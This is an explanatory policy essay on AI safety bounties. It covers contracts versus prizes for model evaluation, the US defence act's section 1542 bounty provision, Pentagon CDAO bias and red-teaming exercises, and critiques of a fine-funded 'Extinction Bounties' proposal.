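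A larger prize would attract more people to the biology test, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to start or finish it. Under a contract, the organiser could pay a named person to complete the test by a certain date, whatever the result.

A contractor can also miss the deadline or do poor work. But the client will know a report is missing, can withhold payment and can hire somebody else. If the law requires the test before release, the developer has to wait for it.

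An auditor in Gujarat who correctly measured every required pollutant had done the job, even if the plant was releasing something else. An AI auditor could likewise run every required test and miss a dangerous ability that none of them covers. A bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for such abilities, provided its rules reward unexpected findings.

Some outside evaluators do not have an auditor's duties. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. It did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access, though it thought outside evaluators should have both. Without them, an evaluator can decline to test a model or a developer can decline to provide one without breaking an agreement.

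### Government bounties in the United States

Congress included an AI bug bounty programme in the US defence act for 2024, which became law on 22 December 2023. Section 1542 gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 180 days, until 19 June 2024, to develop the programme, provided Congress funded it. The programme was to cover foundation models that the military was integrating into its operations. Foundation models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots.

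U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) required the office to develop a programme but provided only that it "may" carry it out. The office also had to brief the congressional defence committees within a year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a bounty under section 1542.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has run related exercises. Its $24,000 contest on bias in language models opened five weeks after the act became law. Akin Gump's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty Focused on Unknown Risks* (2024) describes it as the first of two planned contests and gives its dates as 29 January to 27 February. Craig Martell, who then led the office, thought the results could "powerfully impact" the department's AI policies, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). OrangeSlices'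 *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions a red-teaming exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, which may have been part of the same series.

A later Pentagon exercise, run with help from the technology non-profit Humane Intelligence, used volunteers to test language models for military medicine. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* reports that more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The testers produced over 800 findings of possible flaws and biases.

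The Pentagon planned to use the results to build tests for future products, and it also planned to write a playbook for other parts of the department. It would not name the models, and a spokesperson gave few details of the findings. The exercise concerned ordinary medical use, so it doesn't show whether the Pentagon could run a bounty for dangerous capabilities.

In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues proposed using the next year's defence act to expand the section 1542 programme. Section 1542 doesn't define a bug, but they read it as covering only security flaws and drafted an amendment to add "unsafe model behaviors". Their draft kept the wording that made the programme optional. It also covered only models that the military was integrating, so it would have left out dangerous models that the Pentagon had no plans to use.

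In *How Governments Can Leverage AI Safety Bounties*, Basilowski (2024) considers a broader government programme for frontier models, in which bounties would complement formal audits and could help governments get round slow bureaucracy and visa problems. A foreign specialist could report a finding without first getting a government job. But someone in government would still have to check it, and the specialist might not be eligible to see the most sensitive tests.

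### Rewards paid from fines

A government could also pay for rewards by fining developers. Extinction Bounties, a policy website, proposes very large fines for developing prohibited AI systems. The first person to expose a violation would receive the whole reward. Developers would have to carry insurance, and insurers would inspect them closely to avoid paying out. Anyone in a laboratory could report the others, and the site presents the resulting suspicion among colleagues as an advantage.

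That suspicion could also discourage safety testing. A company that runs a thorough evaluation may produce evidence that leads to a fine, and every employee who sees the result could claim the reward. Managers might run fewer tests, show the results to fewer people or avoid writing them down. They would also have a reason to keep outside evaluators away.

Large rewards could attract false accusations too. If the accuser receives all of a $100 million fine, a baseless claim with a 1% chance of succeeding is worth $1 million on average, provided there is no penalty for making it. The proposal adds to this risk by suggesting that the rules defining a violation could stay "a little fuzzy". Punishing accusers who knowingly lie would help, but it could also frighten honest employees whose evidence is incomplete.

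Insurance would not solve the problem of the fines' size. Extinction Bounties proposes fines that match the expected harm, which for human extinction could exceed what any insurer could pay.

A safer version would put the fines into a general fund and pay fixed prizes for verified findings, whether or not the developer had broken a rule. A hunter could then be paid for showing that a legal model was more dangerous than its developer thought, and would gain nothing extra from getting the developer fined.
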